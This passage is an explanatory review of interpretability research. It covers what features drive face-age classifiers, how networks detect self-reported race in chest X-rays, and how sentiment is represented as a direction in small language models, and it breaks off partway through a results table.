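Lang and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise the features. Participants watched two animations of one feature changing, then picked which of two further animations showed the same feature. They were right 98.3% of the time for the age classifier's features and 85% of the time for the baseline's. Guessing would give 50%. A different group described the most prominent change in one to four words, and all of them used the word "glasses" for the top age feature.

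This is good evidence that the classifier responds to glasses, but not evidence about ageing. Lang and colleagues stress that their edits change the classifier's output and may reflect biases in its training. For example, older people may wear glasses more often in the training photographs. Participants in the second study were also asked only for the most prominent change, so they could have left out a fainter change that accompanied the glasses.

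Ha and Bender (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, tested glasses more directly, on a different network that predicts age in years. When their generator edited young faces to raise the predicted age, it often added glasses or earrings. They then masked the area around the eyes in unedited photographs and used a separate image editor to add glasses there. The predicted age rose by seven years on average and by eleven in the most extreme example. The mask rules out changes to the hair or jaw as the cause, but the editor could have altered the skin around the eyes.

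### What a reproduction confirmed

van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, tried to reproduce StylEx. Lang and colleagues had released one trained model, for perceived age, but could not release their training code. The reproduction team rebuilt the architecture in another framework, loaded the released weights and ran AttFind on 250 faces. The search found the same four top features as the original model: skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses and white hair.

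Glasses came third in this list, whereas Lang and colleagues had described them as the top coordinate in their user study. The original paper also reports a probability of 17% for one example face, but both the rebuilt classifier and the released one gave 39%.

In a repeat of the user study, 30 participants identified the age features correctly 97.8% of the time. They watched animations from the original paper, so this result supports the claim that people can recognise the features but does not test the system that produced them.

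This team has not tested the benefit of training the generator with the classifier, which took Lang and colleagues about a week on eight graphics processors. The team had the computing power for only a small version, trained on handwritten eights and nines, and its classifier labelled every image "eight", which made it useless as a guide. The missing test matters less for age, because the original results show that an ordinary generator does nearly as well. The team also did not report a new figure for the share of age decisions that ten changes can reverse.

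### Changing one property in small steps

AttFind searches for features that no one has named in advance. In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2026) instead start with a named property and measure how strongly a classifier responds to it in one photograph. They edit the photograph with a model that follows written instructions, such as one to turn the hair grey-white. A setting called the guidance scale controls how closely the edited image matches the instruction. They raise it in small steps to produce a series of images from the original to the full edit.

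They then run the classifier on every image in the series and average the size of the change:

score = (1/n) Σ |∇ₓ F(Iₓ)|

Here *Iₓ* is the image at step *x*, *F* is the classifier's output, *n* is the number of images, and ∇ₓ is the slope of the output at that step, which they estimate from neighbouring images. They call the score the *expected property gradient magnitude*. A score of 0.01 means the output moves by about one percentage point per step.

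The vertical bars make every change positive, which matters because an effect can reverse direction. Penzel and Denzler imagine a young person whose brown hair turns grey and then white. An age classifier's probability of "old" might rise as the hair greys, then fall as it turns fully white, because some young people dye their hair platinum blonde. Suppose the probabilities are 0.10, 0.35, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.10. Comparing only the first and last images would show no effect, even though the output changes by an average of 0.25 per step.

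The hair example is a thought experiment, but they found a real effect with the same pattern using toy animals. They photographed each toy as it rotated on a turntable and measured how well CLIP, an image-and-caption model like OpenCLIP, matched the photographs to the animal's name. The match was best from the side and worst from the front and back, so testing only front and back views would have missed most of the effect.

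Random noise can also produce a high score, so Penzel and Denzler add a *shuffle test*. They put the outputs in random order 10,000 times and recompute the score each time. If the output changes smoothly with the property, neighbouring images have similar outputs and shuffling creates large jumps, so the true score is unusually low compared with the shuffled ones. The test can also detect unusually high scores. An effect counts as significant if fewer than 1% of the shuffles give a score as unusual as the true one. A significant result shows that the output varies systematically with the property, but the variation may still be too small to matter.

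The method was validated on three networks that tell cats from dogs. One was trained on ordinary photographs, one on only dark cats and light dogs, and one on only light cats and dark dogs. The two biased networks were right more than 92% of the time on test images with the colours they had trained on, but less than half the time when the colours were reversed.

When the researchers darkened the fur of a light-coloured dog, both biased networks changed their answer and the unbiased one did not. Yet the biased networks scored 0.0109 and 0.0110, only slightly above the 0.0099 of the unbiased one, whose output for "cat" also rose. Over all the test images, the biased networks scored roughly two to four times as high as the unbiased one. A score from one photograph is therefore hard to interpret without looking at the curve it comes from. Darkening the background instead changed no answers, although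 the scores, which ranged from 0.00006 to 0.0006, were all statistically significant.

For these networks, LIME, a heat-map method that hides parts of the image, highlighted the dog's head but did not show whether the fur, ears or muzzle mattered. Penzel and Denzler compared the methods numerically by using each one to predict whether a change in fur colour would change the network's answer. For the heat maps, they measured how much the map changed after the edit. The table gives the accuracy of these predictions.

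| Network | Property gradient | LIME | Best of six heat-map methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 86.1% | 84.7% | 84.8% |
| Trained on dark cats, light dogs | 84.3% | 58.6% | 67.7% |
| Trained on light cats, dark dogs | 82.2% | 56.5% | 67.1% |

The design of the comparison favours property gradients, because their score is computed from the network's outputs during the same edit whose effect it is used to predict. Heat maps give only indirect evidence about those outputs. The comparison still shows that a change in the heat map is a poor sign that the network's answer has changed. Penzel and Denzler present their method as a complement to heat maps, partly because it requires the user to have a property in mind already.

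They also applied the method to age. They trained eight network designs to recognise the label "young" in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and after every round of training tested how the networks responded to greying one young person's hair. DenseNet121's average score, which measures how strongly the network responds to this change, was 0.032 when it had first been trained on general photographs and 0.003 when it started from random weights. Greying the hair changed the pretrained network's answer at 86 of 101 checkpoints and the other's at 5. Their final accuracies were 85.8% and 84.2%, so two networks can be almost equally good at judging age while differing tenfold in how strongly they respond to grey hair on the same face. The result comes from a single photograph, and the researchers warn that it may not hold for others.

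### When an edit changes more than one thing

All of these experiments depend on the edit changing only the intended property. If an edit that whitens hair also deepens wrinkles, the classifier may be responding to the wrinkles. The risk is serious for age because image generators learn from photographs in which the signs of age occur together.

*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) reports that an earlier method called ACE put dark patches on some women's chins when it edited their faces from young to old. The paper attributes the patches to a correlation between beards and age in photographs of men.

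Penzel and Denzler check their edits by eye. In their supplement, they describe prompting the editor to change the brightness of the background and leave the fur alone. In one case it mostly changed the animal, and in another it replaced the animal. They switched to a simple filter that darkens or brightens pixels near the edges of the image, though this could affect the animal too. For the hair edits, they stopped at a moderate guidance scale because higher settings produced artefacts.

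Inspecting the edited images reveals a replaced animal, but a network may also respond to changes too faint for a person to see. A control edit would help detect this. If changing brown hair to a slightly different brown moves the age score as much as turning it grey does, the editing process itself is probably causing the change in score.

Other researchers measure the side effects. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, train a separate predictor *g* for each labelled feature of a face, such as lipstick or a receding hairline. The change in a feature between the original *x* and the edited image *x'* is then

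change = g(x') − g(x)

Averaged over 100 edits that reversed a "young" classifier's decision, the features that changed most were heavy makeup, lipstick and arched eyebrows. This method can reveal an unintended change, but only in a labeled feature. CelebA has no label for hair length, for example, so when the researchers edited faces to change their apparent gender, "wavy hair" appeared among the top features as the nearest substitute. A feature that changed in the image also may not have affected the classifier's decision. Makeup might change along with the skin and have no effect of its own.

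Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, build a check into the edit itself. They split CLIP's representation of an image into components, change one component, and generate the corresponding image. When they rank components by their influence on a classifier, an edit counts only if it passes two tests:

- The real classifier changes its decision on the new image.
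- When CLIP processes the new image, the intended component has moved in the intended direction.

The second test excludes edits that reverse the decision without changing the intended component. It doesn't require the other components to stay the same, so an edit could pass while changing several things. It also can't detect a change that CLIP does not represent. Bender and colleagues tested the method on hair colour in faces, but not on age. Simpler methods for changing hair colour tended to change gender as well.

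Confining an edit to one region is another way to limit side effects. *MaskDiME* (2026) does this with a mask that adapts to the parts of the image relevant to the decision. A mask works well for a smile, but it cannot separate skin tone from wrinkles, because both occupy the same skin. Bender and colleagues note the same limitation in an earlier method that separated its edits by location.

### Age as a direction

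Editing photographs shows what affects a classifier's output, but not how a network represents age internally. *On the rankability of visual embeddings* (2025) tested whether a single direction in a network's activations can put faces in order of age. It scored the orderings by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and about 0 for a random one. On faces aged 21 to 60, a linear probe on one version of CLIP reached 0.81, compared with 0.25 on the same network before training. A more flexible, nonlinear probe reached 0.83, so a single direction captured nearly all the information about age that the nonlinear probe could use.

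Matching faces to captions can understate how much information about age a model's activations contain. In *Analyzing Character Representation in Media Content using Multimodal Foundation Model* (2025), a linear classifier on CLIP's activations scored 60.1 at sorting faces into nine age groups, while matching the same faces to captions such as "A person in the 20-29 age group" scored only 39.8.

Reading age along a direction is different from changing it along one. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (Sobieski and Biecek, 2024) used a generator that compresses each face into a short list of numbers, typically 512. Using a single photograph, Sobieski and Biecek found a direction in the space of these lists that reversed an age classifier's decision on 96% of a test collection. This does not establish that they found an age direction, because the same shift changed different features in different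 faces. It altered the skin and mouth of one woman, and mainly the upper lip of two men, possibly because older men in the photographs more often had moustaches.

Repeating the search from five different photographs produced directions that reversed 96.4% of decisions on average but visibly changed different features. Many directions can therefore move faces across the classifier's boundary between young and old, so a high success rate does not show that any one of them represents age.

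A straight line may also be a poor path for editing age, because the signs of age differ from decade to decade. Ha and Bender took one face, for which their network predicted an age of 20, and edited it towards a series of older ages. The edit to 40 mainly added an earring and changed the smile and nose. The edit to 60 changed the jaw and neck, thinned the hair and added wrinkles, and the edit to 80 also thinned the lips and eyebrows. Any fixed direction would add these changes in the same proportions at every age.

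*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compared straight and curved paths for steering age in models that generate images from text. For "elderly", the curved path scored 0.314 on how well the change matched the request, against 0.256 for the straight path. Its images were also more similar to the originals, scoring 0.784 against 0.694. These results suggest that age follows a curve inside these models, although a more flexible steering method might score better for other reasons.

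## Race and age in medical scans

People can check a face classifier's features by eye. This is harder with medical scans, because networks can detect properties in them that doctors cannot. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. On new patients, their age predictions were off by 3.26 years on average, compared with 7.06 years for always guessing the average age. They predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.97.

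To find out which parts of the eye mattered, the researchers trained additional networks that learn how much weight to give each region, and mapped the weights. Eye doctors judged 100 images without knowing which prediction each map belonged to. They found the blood vessels highlighted in 95% of the age maps and 71% of the sex maps, and the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, in 33% and 78%. They also called the highlighting nonspecific in 38% of the age maps and 50% of the sex maps. The maps came from smaller, less accurate networks, so they are only indirect evidence about the more accurate ones.

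For body-mass index (BMI) and diastolic blood pressure, the maps were often uniform or traced the round border of the photograph. Poplin and colleagues suggest that these signals may be spread throughout the image, but a network that has found little signal could produce the same map. The main network's average error for BMI was 3.29, hardly better than the 3.62 from guessing the average BMI every time.

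### Race as a label on an X-ray

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, studied patient race, which radiologists widely believed to be invisible in scans. They define race as a social, political and legal construct that involves both how others see a person and how the person self-identifies. Their labels are the races that patients reported, and they warn against confusing these with genetic ancestry, which varies more within races than between them. An X-ray can therefore contain only things that correlate with the label, not the label itself.

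They trained networks to label chest X-rays as Asian, Black or White, using three large collections from hospitals in Boston, Stanford and Atlanta. They left out Hispanic patients, whom the collections recorded inconsistently, and groups too small to analyse. Their abstract reports AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays. Networks tested on chest X-rays from a different collection scored 0.91 to 0.98. Networks could also distinguish Black from White patients in chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.96 for a whole scan) and mammograms (0.81).

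### Ruling out simple proxies

The network may estimate some ordinary characteristic, such as body size, and infer race from that. Gichoya and colleagues tested this by predicting race from the recorded characteristics alone. The AUROC was 0.55 for BMI, 0.61 for breast density combined with age, and at most 0.61 for the diseases listed in a patient's labels. Age, sex, disease and body size together reached only 0.65.

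These scores rule out each recorded characteristic as the whole explanation, because a network that only estimated BMI, for example, could hardly do better than a model given the true BMI. A network could still be using related information that the records lack, since an X-ray shows body shape in much more detail than BMI does, and 14 disease labels leave out most of what a radiologist would see.

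The evidence on disease is mixed. Among patients whose X-rays showed no disease, the AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.95, which suggests that disease contributes little. But the published results list an AUROC of 0.75 for a network trained on data with equal disease distributions, and the main text does not discuss this drop. Balancing the groups may have lowered the AUROC by leaving fewer images for training.

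### Looking for race in parts of the image

Gichoya and colleagues then altered the X-rays to find where the information about race was. In some tests they trained a new network on altered images, which shows how much of that information the images still contain. In others they gave altered images to a network trained on ordinary ones. This shows how well the existing network performs on them, but its score may fall just because the images differ from those it was trained on. Some details of these tests appear in their preprint, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), *Reading Race*.

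| Alteration | New network trained? | AUROC | What the result rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the brightest pixels to 60% intensity | Yes | 0.94 to 0.96 for Black patients | The brightness of dense bone as the only cue |
| Keep only the lungs, or everything except the lungs | No | Lower than for the whole image, but higher without the lungs than with only the lungs | The lungs as the only source |
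| Cover the region that a heat map highlights | No | 0.67 or more | The highlighted region as the only source |
| Blank out one of nine patches | Yes | 0.90 to 0.91 | Any one patch as necessary |
| Keep only one of nine patches | Yes | 0.60 to 0.88 | The whole image as necessary |

Bone density was a plausible explanation because earlier studies had found average differences in it between Black and White Americans. Limiting the brightness removes most of the information about density but may leave the outlines of the bones, and the researchers could not check how much bone remained visible.

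Five radiologists examined the heat maps, but no region consistently accounted for the predictions. When the researchers covered a highlighted region with a rectangle enclosing all of its pixels, AUROC fell. This may be due partly to the lost information and partly to the rectangle itself, which was absent from the training images.

The nine-patch test avoids this problem because each network trained on the kind of image it was tested on. It rules out a popular suspicion, that the network reads a marker which technicians leave in one corner of the film. With any patch missing, the AUROC for separating White patients from others stayed at 0.90 or 0.91. Networks that saw a single patch, enlarged to full size, scored as follows:

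| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Middle | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Information about race is spread widely but unevenly across the X-ray. Gichoya and colleagues write that networks usually did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with all of it. This fits the top row, but networks given a patch from the middle row score about 0.1 lower than those given eight patches, and networks given the bottom centre patch do only a little better than guessing.

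### Why removing parts finds nothing

Redundancy defeats a test that removes one part at a time, as the maximum model in the nine-patch example showed. Such a test can also find almost nothing when every patch adds evidence of its own. Suppose that a patch's scores follow a bell curve in each of two groups, with the same spread, and that *d* is the distance between the two averages measured in units of that spread. Then

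AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the nine patches give independent evidence, the distance for the whole image is

d = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₉²)

With the nine scores above, the combined AUROC would be about 0.996. Removing the best patch would lower it only to about 0.992, a difference too small to detect in most experiments.

The real networks scored 0.90 or 0.91 with eight patches, well below what independent evidence would give. This suggests that the patches repeat much of the same information, although the networks may also have combined it imperfectly. Detecting this repetition requires the scores for single patches, since blanking out one patch would have little effect whether the evidence was repeated or independent.

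### Coarse shapes, fine texture and shades of grey

A property that isn't confined to one part of an image might still be confined to a particular level of detail. The *Fourier transform* rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Broad waves give the overall shapes, and narrow waves give edges and texture. A *low-pass filter* keeps only the broad waves, which lie inside a circle of a chosen diameter in the transformed image. A *high-pass filter* keeps only the waves outside the circle. Gichoya and colleagues applied each type of filter to the X-rays, converted the results back to ordinary images and trained new networks on them.

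With the low-pass filter, the networks still predicted race well until the diameter fell to about 10, when the images were badly degraded. With the high-pass filter, they predicted it well up to a diameter of 100, when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the pictures were X-rays. The networks can therefore predict race from either the fine texture or the large shapes alone, so the information is redundant across levels of detail as well as across places.

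Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels similarly left the AUROC above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 it was better than chance. Blurring only the test images lowered the AUROC to between 0.64 and 0.72, but the network had trained on sharp images, so part of the drop came from this mismatch rather than from information lost to the blur.

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, asked whether the shades of grey might reveal race, instead of the physical structure. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, report that Burns's team could identify race from the histogram alone, a count of how many pixels have each shade. A histogram contains no information about location, since shuffling all the pixels would leave it unchanged.

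### Differences in how hospitals take X-rays

The shades of grey in a scan depend on the exposure, the machine and the patient's position as well as the patient's body. Gichoya and colleagues state in their abstract that race detection is not due to "proxies or imaging-related surrogate covariates". They are more cautious in their discussion, where they allow that a combination of features could be partly responsible. Networks trained on images from a single type of machine or a single hospital site could still predict race. For two of their collections, the researchers assumed that the hospitals had imaged patients in the same way regardless of race.

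Later work casts doubt on that presumption. Sutariya and Petersen cite a 2024 article by Lotter in *Nature Communications* as finding that technical parameters, such as the view position, contribute heavily to race detection. *RadDiff* (2026), which describes differences between sets of scans in words, also cites Lotter. According to its summary of the article, the way hospitals take X-rays makes patients of some races look less abnormal, so networks can overlook disease in them.

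One such factor is the direction of the beam. In a posterior-anterior view, the X-rays enter through the patient's back, usually while the patient stands. In an anterior-posterior view, they enter through the chest, often because the patient is too ill to leave bed. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, report that posterior-anterior views made up 24.1% of X-rays for White patients, 27.8% for Asian patients, 31.1% for Black patients and 33.9% for Hispanic patients.

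These differences are too small to explain the result by themselves. If a classifier knew only the view and guessed "Black" for posterior-anterior views and "White" for the others, its AUROC would be

(1 + 0.311 − 0.241) / 2 = 0.535

which is lower than the score for BMI. Small differences in exposure, equipment and positioning could add up to much more, however, and a network can combine them. Lotter's finding therefore narrows the original claim: none of the proxies that Gichoya and colleagues measured accounts for race detection, but the way hospitals take X-rays accounts for a substantial part of it.

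Lang and colleagues applied StylEx, the image generator used for perceived age, to eight medical predictions, including race. They found that the output of another classifier, which predicted whether a chest X-ray was abnormal, correlated with underexposure. A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists reviewed the visible changes, partly to avoid mistaking a difference in medical care or social conditions for a biological one.

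### Race in networks trained for diagnosis

The networks described so far were trained to predict race. Hospitals are more likely to use networks that detect disease, and the earlier results don't show whether those networks also contain information about race. In the preprint, Banerjee and colleagues froze a network trained to find disease and trained a new final layer to predict race from its activations. The AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the group.

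Sutariya and Petersen obtained only 0.639 in a similar test. They had excluded side views, kept one X-ray per patient and varied the training images, all steps that earlier studies linked to less bias. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which step mattered.

They also tested whether removing the area outside the lungs would reduce the information about race. Cropping X-rays to a box round the lungs left the race AUROC at 0.641 on images from the training hospital. On images from another hospital, it lowered the race AUROC from 0.623 to 0.593 and the diagnostic AUROC only from 0.742 to 0.738. Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin round them lowered the race AUROC to 0.566, but it also lowered the diagnostic AUROC to 0.696. They recommend cropping, but the evidence for it is limited. Cropping lowered the race AUROC only at the second hospital, which may mean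 that the race classifier transfers less well, not that the network has lost information about race.

A diagnostic network may contain information about race without having learned it for diagnosis. Sutariya and Petersen report that Glocker and colleagues found about as much racial information in diagnostic networks as in a network trained on ordinary photographs. If a probe for race works nearly as well on a network that has never trained on an X-ray, its success on a diagnostic network mostly shows that the image contains the information and the network has not discarded it.

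### Whether the diagnosis depends on it

Gichoya and colleagues conclude that medical models "appear to make use of" their ability to recognise race, but their experiments tested only whether the models could recognise it. An MIT news article about research published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024, *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, likewise says that diagnostic models seem to use demographic traits as shortcuts.

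Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested this on 230,697 chest X-rays of 60,518 patients from the Boston collection, MIMIC-CXR. A *foundation model* is a network trained on broad data that people then adapt to many tasks. The main analysis covered six of these models, four trained on everyday images, one on biomedical images and one on chest X-rays from elsewhere. They froze each model and took its final activation for every X-ray. They trained one set of linear probes on these activations to predict 24 patient attributes (age, sex, race, BMI and 20 diagnosed conditions) and another to detect ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. For race, they compared only Black and White patients.

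Their measure of use has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to detect a finding from the activations *X*, and record its AUROC.
2. Predict the activations from one attribute *a*, such as race, by linear regression.
3. Subtract the prediction to get X̃ = X − X̂(a).
4. Train a new classifier for the same finding on X̃, and record the fall in AUROC:

dependence = AUROC(X) − AUROC(X̃)

For an attribute with two values, the regression predicts almost exactly the average activation of each group. Suppose the average is (4, 6) for patients with heart failure and (1, 2) for those without it. Subtracting each group's average from its activations moves both averages to (0, 0), so a linear classifier can no longer use them to separate the groups. Unlike directional ablation, this requires a record of each patient's attribute.

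How well a probe could read an attribute was a poor guide to how much the findings depended on it:

| Attribute | AUROC for reading the attribute | Mean fall in AUROC for findings |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.775 | 0.015 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.708 | 0.011 |
| Race | 0.830 | 0.0015 |
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |

Age was both easy to read and useful, with a fall of 0.012. Race ranked 14th of the 24 attributes and sex ranked 21st. The order was nearly the same in all six models.

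Dependence followed the medical connection between attribute and finding much more closely. Kim and colleagues measured this connection with the *odds ratio*. If the odds of an enlarged heart are 3 to 1 among patients with heart failure and 1 to 1 among the rest, the ratio is 3. Across 1,440 combinations of attribute, finding and model, the absolute value of its logarithm accounted for 50.6% of the variation in dependence. For attributes with two values, also including how well a probe could read the attribute explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation.

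This makes sense for heart failure, which causes an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs. Removing its signal removes some of the disease that the classifier is supposed to find, so a large fall doesn't show that the classifier relies on an improper shortcut. The odds ratio explains the result for race less well. Race and age had about equally strong average connections with the findings (0.237 and 0.226 on the logarithmic scale), but the fall for race was only an eighth as large as the fall for age. Kim and colleagues suggest that the connection with race is concentrated in a few findings and arises largely through other illnesses.

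### Unequal accuracy without a race direction

Kim and colleagues also compared accuracy between racial groups. For each model and finding, they calculated the difference between the highest and lowest group AUROC. This difference averaged 0.069, far larger than the fall of 0.0015 from removing race. Removing race barely changed the difference in the six main models, from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation increased it to 0.079.

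The gap between the best and worst of four groups is always positive, even if it arises by chance, and small groups give noisy estimates. When Kim and colleagues averaged over the findings, the groups had nearly equal AUROCs, from 0.752 to 0.767. They attribute the differences mainly to how common each finding is in each group and how it looks there, not to a race signal that a linear method could remove.

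The measure has important limits as a test of whether a model uses an attribute. The method removes only linear information, and a nonlinear classifier could still recover race from what remained with an AUROC of 0.91. A check with nonlinear removal gave the same ranking. Race and sex again had the smallest effects of the five attributes tested, though not quite zero.

The new classifier in step 4 can also compensate for the loss with other signals, just as a network with a blank patch can use the other eight. A small fall shows that a linear classifier can do without the race signal, but the original classifier may still have used it.

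The results come from frozen models with linear classifiers on top, but hospitals commonly use networks trained further for diagnosis. All the data came from one hospital, and more than half of the X-rays came from portable machines. A limited check on the Stanford collection again found almost no fall for race and persistent differences between groups, but it lacked the medical records needed to test how illnesses ranked.

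### Editing the scan instead

Researchers can avoid retraining the classifier by editing the X-ray and keeping the classifier fixed. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment in medical imaging*, used this approach to ask whether a diagnosis would change if the same patient had a different self-reported race:

1. An encoder compresses the X-ray into a list of numbers.
2. A second network shifts these numbers so that they contain as little information about race as possible.
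3. A generator rebuilds the X-ray from the shifted numbers, once for each racial label.
4. The diagnostic classifier runs on all the versions, and a statistical test checks whether its answers depend on the label.

The edits removed most of what a race classifier could detect. The classifier separated real X-rays of two groups with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, but converting one group's images to match the other's lowered this to between 0.55 and 0.59. Another classifier, trained to tell converted images from real ones, scored only 0.54 to 0.58, so the edits left few obvious traces.

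Ma and colleagues tested 100 diagnostic classifiers on each of two collections of scans, for five diseases. They grouped the classifiers by how often their predictions stayed the same when the racial label changed. Among classifiers whose predictions stayed the same less than 80% of the time, their test flagged about 96% as dependent on race. It also flagged about 15% of the most stable classifiers, three times the target false-alarm rate of 5%. For fluid around the lungs, all the classifiers fell in the less stable range.

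This is evidence that edits to the race signal change diagnoses, but the detection rates are less informative than they look. On real scans, the stability measure and the test use the same kind of generated images, so an error in the generator would affect both. The main danger is that the generator could also change signs of disease. The researchers checked that the images looked realistic and matched the intended race, but they did not report directly checking that signs of each disease remained after the edit. They recommend that radiologists inspect the images.

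In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) did have radiologists examine their edits, which add a disease without changing the patient's race. The radiologists judged 93% of the images realistic and found the requested disease in 89% to 99% of cases for the six diseases kept in the study. When the researchers added one disease, every diagnostic model they tested also changed its predictions for others. Adding a lung mass, for example, raised one model's predictions for all the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentile points. Some of these changes may be correct, because an enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images edited to show fluid in the lungs and in 35% to 50% of the images for each of the other diseases. The result still fits the ranking by Kim and colleagues, in which findings depended more on related illnesses than on race or sex.

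The studies by Kim and Ma measure different things, which may be why they seem to disagree about race. Kim's uses AUROC, which depends only on how a classifier ranks patients, while Ma's looks for changes in individual diagnoses. Suppose a classifier gives two Black patients probabilities of 0.45 and 0.60 for a disease, and converting their X-rays to the "White" label raises these to 0.55 and 0.70. With a cut-off of 0.5, the first patient's diagnosis changes, but the ranking stays the same. Race could therefore alter many diagnoses while contributing almost nothing to AUROC.

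The classifiers also differ. Ma and colleagues used networks trained for diagnosis, which could have learned a racial shortcut during that training, unlike a frozen general-purpose model. Their edits may also change more than race. If a generator learns that X-rays of Black patients more often have a certain exposure or view, changing the race label may also change the exposure or view, which could affect the diagnosis. Ma and colleagues propose applying their method to the hospital and imaging site next, which would help show how much of the apparent effect of race comes from how the hospital took the X-ray.

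## Sentiment in written text

Sentiment is how positive or negative a piece of writing is about its subject. The simplest way to measure it is to count the warm words in a text and subtract the cold ones. That works for "a charming, funny film", but words also change one another's effect:

- "The soup was good" and "The soup was not good" contain the same warm word.
- "It was slow and gloomy, but I loved it" recommends a film more strongly than "I loved it, but it was slow and gloomy", although both sentences use exactly the same words.
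- "The cast is superb, the music is gorgeous, and I left after twenty minutes" has two warm words and no cold ones, yet it is a bad review.
- "Anna adored the play that Ben loathed" has no single sentiment. To predict whether Anna will go again, a reader must attach each feeling to the right person.

Sentiment therefore depends partly on the sum of the cues and partly on how they relate to each other. To handle sentences like these, a language model has to combine information from several words, and researchers have looked for where the result appears in its activations.

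### A direction from toy reviews

In 2017, Radford and colleagues studied a network that predicts text one character at a time and found that the value of a single neuron tracked the sentiment of reviews. They then fixed that value while the network was writing. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) reports that when the value was set to zero, the network produced text that human labellers judged negative.

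Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a direction instead of a neuron. They studied versions of GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models, with at most 2.8 billion parameters. These models are very small by today's standards, but later studies of sentiment build on the results.

Their training data were toy reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", which the model should continue with a word like "great". In the negative version, words such as "horrible" and "hated" replace the positive ones. The adjectives came from a pool of 85 and the verbs from a pool of 8. At each layer, the researchers recorded the activation at the adjective and looked for a sentiment direction in five ways. Two were the difference of means and the weight vector of a logistic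 regression probe. The other three work as follows:

- K-means sorts the activations into two clusters without using any labels, and the direction joins the centres of the clusters.
- Principal component analysis, which also ignores the labels, finds the direction along which the activations vary most.
- *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds the direction that changes the model's output most when researchers swap activations along it.

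Tigges and colleagues compared directions using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the directions from logistic regression and the difference of means were almost identical (0.99). The DAS direction was a little further from both (0.87) and furthest from the K-means direction (0.73). A random direction never had a similarity above 0.03 with any of them. The team concluded that all five methods had found noisy versions of a single direction.

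Readings along this direction also made sense outside the toy reviews. The researchers asked GPT-4 to label the words with the most extreme readings in ordinary web text, and its labels agreed with the readings 78% to 89% of the time, depending on the method. A direction that K-means had found from 60 English adjectives also gave sensible readings on the opening of *Harry Potter* in French, though the researchers checked this only by eye.

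The direction also passed a test that a word count would fail. In phrases such as "You never fail", the reading at "fail" was negative in GPT-2's first layer, before the model has done much to combine the word with "never". By the tenth layer, the reading had turned positive in 26 of 27 examples with the DAS direction, in all 27 with logistic regression and in 21 with principal component analysis. The later readings therefore reflect what a word means in its sentence, not just the word itself.

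### How distributed alignment search works

The other four methods use only activations. DAS also uses the model's output, measured in *logits*, the raw scores the model gives to possible next words before converting them to probabilities. The search uses pairs of reviews with opposite sentiment, where one review is the recipient and the other is the donor.

1. Run the model on the donor and store its activation *g* at one layer and position.
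2. Run the model on the recipient, which has activation *h* at the same place.
3. Replace only the part of *h* that lies along a unit direction *u*, using the donor's reading:

   h' = h + (g·u − h·u)u

4. Let the model finish, and measure how strongly its output now favours the donor's answer:

   score = logit(donor's answer) − logit(recipient's answer)

5. Adjust *u* slightly to raise the score, leaving the model itself unchanged, and repeat with other pairs.

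Suppose *u* = (0.6, 0.8), the recipient's activation is (1, 0) and the donor's is (5, 2). Their readings along *u* are 0.6 and 4.6, so step 3 adds 4*u* to the recipient's activation and produces (3.4, 3.2), which has a reading of 4.6. This leaves the recipient's component at right angles to *u* unchanged.

Steps 1 to 3 alone are called *directional patching*, and they work with a direction from any source. In the remaining steps, DAS chooses a direction by its effect, much as AttFind chose style coordinates by their effect on an age classifier. This is riskier because the chosen direction can change the output through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Tigges and colleagues warn that DAS may also overfit its training examples or push activations outside their normal range.

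### Similar directions with different effects

To test the directions on real text, the researchers used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of 10,662 one-sentence film reviews in which people have labelled every phrase. They kept phrases that a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters classified correctly, and made 460 pairs of phrases with opposite sentiment and equal length. They swapped the activations along each direction in a single layer. The table gives each method's best result over all layers. The toy reviews in this test used adjectives that the methods had not seen.

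| Direction | Toy reviews flipped | Treebank phrases flipped | Average shift in logit difference, Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% | 47.0% |
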